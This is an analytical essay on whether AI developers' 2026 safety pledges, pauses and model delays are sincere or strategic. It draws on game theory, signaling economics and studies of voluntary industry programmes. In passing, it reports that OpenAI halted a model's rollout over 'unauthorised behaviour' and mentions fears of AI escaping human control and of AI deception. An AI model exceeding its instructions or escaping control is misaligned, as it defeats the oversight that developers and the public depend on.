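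The outcome depends on how great the risk is. When risk is low, the firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so pacing cannot last. When risk is high, constant racing cannot last, because a firm that is ahead gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never pauses. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can do better by departing from the pattern alone. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one worked example, a firm that is slightly ahead slows down until its rival, which races throughout, catches up. The firm that slowed down earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

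That sacrifice is small, and it comes from one choice of numbers, but it is enough to deter a firm that cares only about money. Fudenberg and Koh's result also complicates the division into two types, because a firm in the middle range will join a rival's restraint to protect its own future profits, even if it receives no praise for doing so. A firm can therefore follow a rival into restraint without caring about anyone outside the company.

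Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that can hide its newest technology until release. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. This gives a sincere company another reason to wait, though outside evaluators could weaken that reason if rivals learned their findings.

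Other researchers have built games in which caution looks worse. In one by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reuses, a company facing a safe rival earns 2.4 in a round by developing unsafely and 1.0 by developing safely. Against an unsafe rival, the figures are 2.0 and 0.6. As with the 5 in the table, the careless choice earns more immediately whatever the rival does, but the company later faces a growing risk of a setback.

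A company's position in the race matters too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, one of them ahead, and assigns a payoff of 1 to the side that wins safely and 1 − W to the side that loses safely. If W is close to zero, coming second is nearly as good as winning, so a side loses little by waiting for the other. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. The policy specialist Aditya Sinha describes a model with the same elements, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in an opinion piece for The New Indian Express. In one of its four situations, both sides would like to pause but fear that the other will exploit them, which is the assurance game again. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Sinha argues that when politicians say that whoever wins AI wins everything, they push W to its maximum and leave less room for any agreement. If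 he is right, the risk of going first depends partly on how much people believe winning is worth.

Accounts differ on how much Anthropic loses by slowing down. The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* reports Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying its Mythos models over the risk of hacking. This is the company's own estimate. An article in Hindustan Times argues that slowing down would barely reduce Anthropic's revenue, since its models are already good enough for the businesses that provide most of its income. A general pause might even help the company if it also held back the cheaper open-source models that are taking its customers. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down by themselves.

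If Sacks is right, slowing down resembles Case A, and companies that waited for a rival look slightly worse. If Amodei is right, it is closer to Case B. Giving evaluators access is closer to Case A, since a company can do it without falling behind its rivals. Altman's reply of 12 September covered both subjects. Following Anthropic should count slightly against OpenAI on evaluators, but may count slightly in its favour on slowing down.

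### Imitation and common cause

The calculation assumes that a follower is reacting to a leader, but the same development may have persuaded both. Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slowdown were the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors, and either could have persuaded both the leader and the follower.

Legislators have a practical reason to care about the difference. In remarks reported in NDTV's *Governments Should Listen*, the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that governments should listen when the laboratories ask for speed limits. His argument is stronger if the laboratories reached that view separately. Support from outsiders is also more persuasive when it is independent, which is relevant here because Sunak advises Anthropic.

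Work done before the rival's move is the best sign of a common cause. Hassabis does well on this test, since he had called for an American standards body about two months before Amodei's essay, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Developers would share new models with this body 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, the laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. When Hassabis followed Amodei on 12 September by praising his essay, he pointed back to his own published proposal and said that the details still needed working through. A group of researchers had proposed a coordinated delay before Hassabis did, under the name "Plan A".

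The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman's claim that OpenAI had already been discussing pacing. This could well be true, since the period he describes came after the break-in, which should have led any developer to discuss it. But the period also came after employees of several developers published their letter on pacing, and outsiders have only Altman's word for what OpenAI's leaders discussed. A dated draft or a budget approved in August would be much better evidence than his recollection.

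The content of a proposal may help where no such papers are available. A company that has thought a problem through will usually arrive at some details of its own. Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026) reports that Hassabis's standards body might resemble FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and coordinate their testing with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would have to vet key staff and set aside resources for safety research. None of this looks copied from Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside each company. Altman, however, pledged the same kind of evaluators with the same employee-like access, so OpenAI was probably copying that item, whatever it had discussed beforehand.

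Differences from the original proposal are not always a good sign. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk followed "Dario is right" with his own version. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but said companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. This leaves out Amodei's main request, which was to slow the improvement of the models themselves. Sinha adds that in August Musk was one of three company heads who telephoned the president to stop a proposed self-regulating body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the leading laboratories. He may have objected only to that body. But the call came after the July break-in, so if the break-in changed his mind about restraint, it did not do so right away.

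The reasons a company gives for changing its mind offer a further check if they are more specific than "recent developments". Amodei says he rejected a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His account of the break-in links to an investigation that METR published on 26 August, about two weeks before his essay. Readers can check whether the investigation found what he says it did, and whether researchers can learn more from studying current models than they could from earlier ones.

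A common cause does not prove sincerity, however. A frightening incident gives a sincere company a reason to act and a strategic company an audience, so both will speak soon afterwards. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know when the company learned of the danger as well as when the public did. A sincere company should start to act when it learns of the danger, even if nobody outside has heard, while a strategic one will wait for the headlines. OpenAI knew about the hijacked German website for weeks but called for mandatory rules only after the Reuters report. It may have been responding to the publicity, or it may have spent those weeks finding out what had happened. An observer would need internal records to tell which.

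A company may also go second to see how the first one fares. *Strategic Timing of IPOs and Disclosure* (Aghamolla and Guttman, 2021) describes how firms may delay selling shares to the public until they have seen how investors receive another firm's offering. An AI developer could likewise wait to see the response to a rival's safety pledge. A sincere developer would want to know whether customers punish caution and a strategic one whether they reward it, so the timing of their announcements would again look alike.

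### When the leader chooses the moment

Leaders benefit from the tables' assumption that a strategic company goes first only one time in twenty. That rate would rise if credit for going first became valuable enough, as it might for a company about to list on the stock market. Suppose that in Case A a coming listing makes strategic companies lead with probability 0.25, follow with 0.45 and stay silent with 0.30. A leader is then 55% likely to be sincere and a follower 53%, so an observer learns almost nothing from seeing a company go first.

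Amodei published his September essay ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which raises the suspicion that it was meant to help the listing. A warning that a company's product could escape human control also advertises how powerful the product is, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype. The Hindustan Times article holds that none of his proposals would seriously hurt the business, which suggests that Anthropic risked little by issuing the warning. Being frank about danger before a listing can also help a company legally. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, told the paper that once regulators have signed off a company's disclosures of risk, those disclosures limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. But he was talking about the formal filing, which Anthropic could have made without the essay.

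The same article points out that the essay would be a strange sales pitch. Companies seldom tell prospective investors that their best products may be catastrophic, and the furore could have led the underwriters to cut the price or postpone the sale. Mint's *How Amodei's stubbornness may become a liability for Anthropic* put the expected valuation at about $1.3 trillion in the week of the listing, down from $2 trillion a few weeks earlier. But investors were selling technology shares in general, so the fall is weak evidence of the essay's effect. The shares then opened 34% above the offer price, and by the end of the day the company was worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Someone could use these figures to argue either that the warnings helped the sale or that they hurt it.

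Altman may have given up nothing by ruling out a listing in 2026. Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before the following year.

*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) treats strategic timing more generally. It models someone who wants to look good on a fixed date, such as an election or the first day of trading, and chooses when to release information that the public will then examine. Speaking early makes the speaker more credible but gives the public more time to discover a fraud. Honest speakers benefit from both the credibility and the scrutiny, so they speak as soon as they have something to say, while dishonest speakers benefit only from the credibility and speak later on average.

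An invented example shows how the two effects balance. Suppose observers would see a 40% chance that a company is honest if it spoke only on the eve of its listing. If it speaks three months earlier, a dishonest company has a 50% chance of being exposed in the meantime, which would reduce that estimate to zero. An honest company runs no such risk. A dishonest company is indifferent between the two dates only if observers initially give an early speaker a 67% chance of being honest. If the company gets through the three months without exposure, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 80%. A dishonest company has a 50% chance of reaching that 80%, so it can expect 40% on average, the same as if it had waited. An honest company is certain to reach 80%, so it speaks early.

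Gratton and colleagues found support for this in two sets of American data. Scandals about presidents seeking re-election cluster towards the end of the campaign, as they would if opponents held back the weaker stories. Companies whose shares did better in the long run after going public tended to leave more time between announcing the offering and the first day of trading.

Investors and journalists had more than two months before the listing to examine Amodei's essay of 12 September. He published it soon after METR's investigation, one of the sources he cites, so there is no sign that he held it back. His promise at the Nasdaq on the morning of the listing is much weaker evidence. He said that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. He said this when the company had its largest audience, and investors had no time to test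 it before trading began. By then METR had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

A long earlier record is the best answer to the suspicion that a leader spoke out to help a stock market listing. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) was among the first reports of Anthropic's preparations, saying in early December 2025 that the company had brought in a law firm. Whatever Amodei said before then is harder to explain as preparation for a listing. He had worked on the risks of AI since 2016 and had argued for regulation before the Senate in 2023. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* describes his public quarrels in 2025, when he used The New York Times to attack a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation and called for controls on chip exports to China. His call for export controls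 drew a public rebuke from the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and someone who only wanted credit could have chosen less contentious positions.

The record can be added to the calculation as a second piece of evidence. For the leader with a coming listing, the estimated chance of sincerity was 55%. If 60% of sincere companies and only 20% of strategic ones would have built up such a record, the estimate rises to 78%. But if a record of caution was useful all along, for instance in recruiting, a strategic company might also have cultivated one from the beginning. If 40% of strategic companies would have done so, the estimate rises only to 64%.

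A long record is also evidence only for the position it covers. Amodei has warned about the dangers of AI and called for regulation for many years, but his record on slowing down is short. He opposed the idea in 2023, and his remark at Davos came after the first reports of a listing. Anthropic's conduct is mixed. The Straits Times notes that critics object to a change in the company's pledge to halt development if it cannot reduce the risks, and that Anthropic released a new version of one of its most powerful models days after the September essay. thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts its interests. Amodei's long record makes it unlikely that he invented his fears for the stock market, but it is a poor guide to how far Anthropic will slow down because of them.

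## What other industries show about early and late adopters

Researchers have tried to measure whether late adopters of a standard among city governments, hospitals, power companies and chemical plants act on it less. Most of them started from a theory that organisations take up accepted practices partly to look respectable to regulators, customers and one another. Adopting a policy in name is often enough for that, so an organisation may do so and carry on as before, which is called symbolic adoption. The theory predicts that this is more common among late adopters. The first organisations adopt a practice because it solves a problem they have. Once many others have adopted it, not having it looks bad, so organisations that never had the problem adopt it too.

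### Cities and hospitals

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, trace the idea that early and late adopters act for different reasons partly to a 1983 study by Tolbert and Zucker of American cities that introduced formal civil service procedures between 1880 and 1935. Cities that did so before 1915 seem to have been trying to fix particular administrative problems. Later ones seem to have acted because a respectable city was by then expected to have such procedures. This is evidence about why cities adopted the reform, not about whether the late ones went on handing out jobs as favours.

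*Customization Or Conformity?*, a 1997 study by Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, examined how more than 2,700 American hospitals used total quality management, a set of methods for finding and correcting faults in routine work. Early adopters adapted the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy from taking on the standard version. Similarly, Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a 2004 study in which the first companies to adopt ISO 9000, an international quality standard, outperformed those that followed.

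However, copying is not always a bad sign. A hospital that waits until others have worked out a method may sensibly choose the version most of them use. If AI companies copy each other in the access they give outside evaluators, that could even help the public, because developers that grant the same access are easier to compare.

### The power companies' climate pledge

The closest parallel to the AI pledges is Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme that the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry started in 1995. Each participating company chose its own target for limiting greenhouse gases by 2000 and reported its progress every year. Companies that missed their targets faced no penalty, and any company could leave at any time. The industry was worried about new regulation and openly hoped voluntary cuts would make it unnecessary.

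Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large companies that together produced three-quarters of the sector's carbon dioxide. They counted companies as early joiners if they signed at a March 1995 ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore, after more than a year of negotiations over the terms. Late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998.

| | Companies | Earlier investment in air pollution controls | Emissions per unit of electricity, 1996–2000 |
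|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 62 | Highest | Significantly lower than non-participants |
| Late joiners | 21 | Lowest | No significant difference from non-participants |
| Non-participants | 49 | In between | (Basis of comparison) |

Companies that joined the programme early might have had lower emissions anyway, so Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each company was to join early, late or never, based on factors such as its size, its past investment and the politics of its state. They then used those probabilities to explain its emissions. Early joining was associated with lower emissions, but late joining was not. When they analysed all participants together, the programme made no significant difference.

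The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The estimate implies that an early joiner starting at the 1996 average of 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would have cut its emissions by 70%, to 0.204 tons, by 2000. That is a large fall for a voluntary programme without penalties. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a relative decrease of 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants, but these figures equal the total falls divided by five, so they are probably yearly averages. The equation also doesn't adjust for each company's emissions before the programme, so early joiners may have been cleaner from the start. With only 21 late joiners, the estimate for that group is too imprecise to rule out that they did considerably better or worse than non-participants.

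The study also found that early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and that they spent more on dealings with regulators. They were more often members of the trade association and among the biggest sellers in their state. They had a strong interest in heading off a law, but they also seem to have done the most, so early action can be real even when it is self-interested.

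Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than even the companies that never joined, so they would have had to make bigger changes to cut emissions. They also had less reason to think anyone would notice if they did nothing. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged at an environmental summit in 1992, so a company that signed after that could assume the programme would succeed without its help. But staying out could be embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit organisation put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Such a company could answer this criticism by signing, whether or not it changed anything at its power stations.

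### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's experience shows the risk of relying too much on the date of adoption. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

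The programme told companies what to do but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the main study the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

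King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme against official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally emit. They counted a plant that emitted more than that as a poor performer, and averaged the scores of a company's plants to get the company's score.

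Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they did not catch up. In the simpler comparisons, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the programme had not made members improve faster, and were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

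Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during this time. In one of the estimates, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, membership protected companies from pressure, which fell on non-members instead. A less damning explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which made their emissions look higher relative to 1990 than they really were.

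Companies that joined Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996 resembled the founding members in most respects, and there was no sign that they improved faster after joining. Not all the founders were enthusiasts, since they had to adopt the programme to stay in the association. Adoption therefore looks symbolic among early and late members alike. Anyone who trusted the founders because they joined first would have been wrong about many of them.

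The two programmes may have differed because their members were under different kinds of pressure. Early joiners of Climate Challenge faced regulators and legislators who could act against them individually. Chemical companies were mainly protecting a shared reputation. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) points out that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the consequences often fall on the whole industry rather than on the companies responsible. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others.

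King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry, whose safety institute was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which once ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes use pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care moved in that direction. A defender of the programme quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

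### How observers judge timing

The studies so far concern what companies did. Psychologists and marketing researchers have instead studied what people conclude about a company's motives from when it acts.

Much of this work rests on the discounting principle, which the social psychologist Harold Kelley set out in the early 1970s. People give less weight to one possible cause of an action when they can see another plausible cause. Observers are likely to attribute an unprompted safety pledge to a company's concern for safety, but less likely to do so if the company makes the same pledge during a scandal, because the scandal could also explain it.

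People can easily take this reasonable principle too far. Suppose half of all companies care about safety and half, independently, are under public pressure, and that a company makes a pledge if either is true. Of 100 companies, 75 will pledge, and 50 of those (67%) care about safety. Now suppose an observer learns that one of the 75 was under pressure. Of the 50 companies under pressure, 25 care about safety, so the estimate for that company falls to 50%, the same as before it pledged. Learning about the pressure removes the reason to think better of the company, but gives no reason to think worse of it.

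In the experiments reported in *The Impact of Perceived Corporate Social Responsibility on Consumer Behavior* (Becker-Olsen, Cudmore and Hill, 2006), a social initiative improved consumers' opinion of a company only if it suited the company's business and the company had acted before it was in trouble. Safety testing suits an AI developer's business, so on these results a developer that announced it after others had would lose credit mainly for being late.

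Self-interest does not always count against a company. Ellen, Webb and Mohr (2006), in *Building Corporate Associations*, found that consumers usually attribute mixed motives to companies that support good causes. They responded well when they thought a company was acting on its values or pursuing ordinary business goals such as keeping customers, and badly when they thought it was exploiting the cause or giving in to pressure from others. By that standard, Amodei's open admission that good safety practices help Anthropic recruit should do the company little harm, and the suspicion that OpenAI acted because everyone was watching is more damaging.

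Speaking early also carries a risk. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, gave people a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. People judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came afterwards. But they still thought less of a company that spoke afterwards than of one they had read nothing inconsistent about.

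A company therefore looks more sincere if it speaks before anyone asks, but a later lapse will look worse. If it waits for a scandal, people will attribute its statement to the scandal, though they will have no earlier promise to hold against it. The findings are compatible because observers judge a company's motives when it makes a statement and compare its words with its deeds when it lapses.

People who judge AI companies by how hypocritical they look will be hardest on the one that promised most. Critics can object that Anthropic weakened its pledge to halt development, but they can't make that objection to a developer that never promised to halt and never would have. Some of the extra blame is fair, since in an assurance game rivals may hold back because they believed the promise, but the developer that promised nothing has not behaved any better.

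The impressions these experiments measure can be wrong. In Climate Challenge, the early joiners were under the most political pressure. An observer who applied the discounting principle would have given them the least credit, although they were the only participants whose emissions were significantly lower. People also reward announcements without checking what follows. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a 1998 study by Westphal and Zajac, in which the stock market reacted favourably when companies adopted new long-term incentive plans, even if they never implemented them.

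### From 132 power companies to a handful of developers

Delmas and Montes-Sancho's result is an average, so it is a poor guide to a group as small as the frontier developers. Even with 21 late joiners, they could not estimate the effect of joining late precisely. If late adopters in general are less likely to act on a standard, that should slightly lower an observer's estimate of how likely OpenAI is to do so, but OpenAI could easily be an exception.

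There are so few frontier AI developers that one can't sign a pledge, do nothing and expect nobody to notice, as a medium-sized power company could in 1997. Nor can it assume the effort will succeed without it, because a pledge to slow down means little if one of the leading developers ignores it. Both points suggest that joining late is less likely to be symbolic in AI than it was in electricity. But a famous company also gets more publicity for signing, so it has more to gain from an empty pledge.

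"Late" also means something different for AI companies. The late power companies signed between several months and more than three years after the ceremony, when others had already settled the terms. Altman followed Amodei within hours, before either company had publicly worked out what the evaluators would be allowed to see. OpenAI therefore looks more like an early joiner if the test is whether a company helped design the arrangement. The companies that signed the White House Accord together on 29 September were all early by the ceremony test, so the date of signing cannot distinguish between them.

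A bigger obstacle is that there is no agreed measure of how safely an AI company operates. Delmas and Montes-Sancho could use tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and King and Lenox could add up pounds of toxic chemicals from a public register. Even so, King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". Outsiders can count an AI developer's evaluators, or the weeks by which it delayed a model, but these figures measure inputs rather than results. They resemble the practices in the Responsible Care codes, which companies could follow without polluting any less. A developer could likewise give evaluators all the access it promised and then release a dangerous model over their objections.

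Waiting for evidence is a bigger problem in AI because the technology changes so quickly. An early evaluation of Climate Challenge, covering its first two years, found no significant difference between participants and non-participants, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho needed data up to 2000 to find one among the early joiners. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a comparable study might arrive after several generations of models had been replaced. But rapid releases also give outsiders more chances to check a pledge, because they can ask of each new model whether the evaluators saw it in time and whether the company acted on the findings.

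The finding about earlier investment carries over best. The power companies that joined late and achieved little had spent less on pollution controls before the programme existed, which anyone could have checked on the day they signed. For an AI developer, the equivalent is how much it spent on outside testing, and how much access it gave testers, before a rival made the subject popular. A company that was already doing some of this work will find a new pledge easier to keep, whatever its motive for making it. Outsiders should ask for evidence sooner from a company that had done none, because it has more to change.

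## What an announcement costs and what it binds

If a developer paid for outside testing before doing so earned praise, outsiders can measure what it spent. Most announcements have no such spending behind them, so outsiders have to judge the announcements themselves. Economists have worked out when people should believe a statement that costs nothing, and what a costly act reveals about whoever performs it.

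### Statements that cost nothing

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One party knows something that another must act on, and the first can send any message without penalty. Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator initially considers every level equally likely and chooses how strictly to restrict the AI model on the same scale. The regulator wants the strictness to match the danger, but the company wants it to be 0.1 lower.

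The company cannot credibly report its model's exact danger, because it wants strictness set 0.1 lower than the regulator does. If the regulator believed its reports, a company whose model stood at 0.6 would report 0.5. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, and the company would then report 0.4. But the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "above", the regulator sets strictness at 0.85, the midpoint between 0.7 and 1, and if it says "below", at 0.35. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the company wants a strictness of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which it says. With a more dangerous model it prefers 0.85, and with a safer one 0.35, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted strictness 0.25 lower than the regulator does, the regulator could learn nothing from its messages.

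Cheap talk is informative when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. A company that wants credit for caution would like the public to think it is cautious even if it isn't, so the public learns almost nothing from the company's claim to be cautious.

### Costs that only a sincere company would pay

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how the difficulty of an action can make it a useful signal. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. Even a degree that taught nothing useful could then identify them, as long as less able people found earning it more trouble than the higher wage was worth.

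A safety measure distinguishes sincere companies from strategic ones when the reward for taking it is more than it costs a sincere company but less than it costs a strategic one. Suppose the credit for pausing a model is worth 10, and the pause costs a sincere company 6 and a strategic company 14. The sincere company gains 4 by pausing, while the strategic company would lose 4 and so doesn't pause. Anyone who sees a company pause can therefore conclude that it is sincere.

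The costs can differ even if both companies lose the same sales. If each loses 14 in sales but the sincere company values the safety it gains at 8, its net cost is 6.

Now suppose a social media post earns the same credit at a cost of 1 to either company. Each gains 9 by posting, so both post. An observer who thought a company was 50% likely to be sincere should still think so after reading the post.

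The reward matters as much as the cost. If a scandal raises the credit for a pause from 10 to 15, the strategic company gains 1 by pausing and will do so. Pausing then no longer distinguishes a sincere company from a strategic one, as it did in a quiet year. Follow-on announcements are especially prone to this problem because companies make them when the subject is already popular.

How much a developer loses by pausing can also depend on things unrelated to its sincerity. A developer with a long lead might lose 6, and one that is barely ahead might lose 14. A pause would then show which developer had the longer lead.

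### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a threat believable. It sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover whatever happens next, for example by moving troops to a border. It ties its hands when it threatens war in public, because voters will punish it if it backs down.

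A promise of restraint binds a company if the company would lose a lot by breaking it. Suppose the promise earns credit worth 10, and anyone caught breaking it loses 20. A company that plans to break it and has a 60% chance of being caught expects to lose 12, more than the 10 it gains, so it will not make the promise. At 40%, it expects to lose only 8, so the promise is worth making. A strategic company might also make the promise and then keep it for fear of the penalty, in which case outsiders would get the restraint despite being wrong about the company's motives.

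The analogy with threats is imperfect. A government that is willing to fight loses nothing by saying so, because it never has to back down. Even a sincere developer, though, may hesitate to make a promise that will be burdensome to keep.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They add two categories of cost to Fearon's. Installment costs are incurred over time, as when a company submits to continuing verification. Reducible costs are incurred up front but may be recovered later, as when a company invests in models whose workings people can interpret. *Decoding Intentions* calls a signal costly if backing down would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially. This standard is looser than Spence's, because the harm could be too small to deter a strategic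 company.

Imbrie and colleagues' main corporate example compares OpenAI with Anthropic. In March 2023 OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, which described at length the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. Researchers liked the card, but Imbrie and colleagues judged it less successful as a wider signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Four months earlier OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and competitors had hurried to catch up. Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Imbrie and colleagues treat the revenue it may have lost as an installment cost that made its commitment more credible.

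OpenAI could have claimed a delay of its own, since it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for months before release, according to the system card. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei put Anthropic's delay at roughly six months and said the company had been unsure of the model's safety properties. The press profile *Who is Helen Toner the Australian woman ousted from the board* quotes the report as giving a different reason, to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic may have had both reasons, but they imply different release dates. A company worried about a race should wait for its rivals even after tests have shown its own model to be safe.

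Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out. Futurism, citing The New York Times, reports that Altman reprimanded her in an email and wrote that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation. Her board seat is a reason to read the comparison carefully, although it gave her little motive to favour Anthropic.

The restraint the report admired may not have lasted. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as a frontier model. A delay in 2022 was costly if it lost Anthropic customers, but it did not bind the company to delay the next model.

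### The pauses and delays of 2026

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how "fakeable" a signal is, meaning how easily a company could send it without doing what the signal stands for. To apply this test to the sacrifices of 2026, outsiders need to verify what a company gave up and know whether it would have given that up anyway.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company stopped some work on its models after finding that the forthcoming Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI was therefore not copying its main rival this time, which counts in its favour.

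OpenAI had a commercial reason to pause. Several senior safety staff had left, including the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would leave without a pause. If he is right on both points, the pause was sincere and also helped OpenAI keep its researchers. A company acting strategically might also have paused if its staff were as unhappy.

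The pause of late September was the larger sacrifice because it covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI has put no figure on the "real competitive cost" it claims, and outsiders cannot tell how far its models would otherwise have advanced. Any company would have had to repair its containment after the break-in at Hugging Face, if only to avoid lawsuits. Some of the delay was therefore unavoidable, and only the time OpenAI spent beyond the minimum repair can indicate genuine commitment. Measuring that time would require access to OpenAI's records.

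Outsiders can verify a shelved product more easily than a halted training run, because they can see that the model is not on sale. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and another break-in would have been expensive for OpenAI, so a company that cared only about money might have made the same decision, perhaps a little later.

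Altman's remark about going public is the weakest of these signals. Anyone can check whether OpenAI lists its shares, but the company had not expected to be ready in 2026 anyway. Altman also left himself free to change his mind, since he told Fortune that this would "right now be an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Hindustan Times.

On 30 November OpenAI made another sacrifice by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Rivals could learn something from the figures if they are accurate. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains, the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so nobody else can verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures. OpenAI would lose very little by publishing inaccurate ones unless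 someone inside the company exposed them.

Anthropic gave more detail about its delay. Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

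Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It has also begun to train and run its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research aimed at making the next one more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. One would expect this gap in an assurance game, but it also means that Anthropic has so far accepted less than a quarter of the delay it recommends.

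It is unclear whether Anthropic would have waited anyway. The conservative blog HotAir reproduces a social media post claiming that the company had missed its schedule and presented the slip as moral restraint. The post offers no evidence, but outsiders cannot refute it because the original schedule was not public. They would need to know whether the data and computers were ready in November, and how Anthropic used the computers during the six weeks. If it used them to serve paying customers or train other models, it lost less than readers might assume from the word "delay". METR would be well placed to find out, since it had already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff there.

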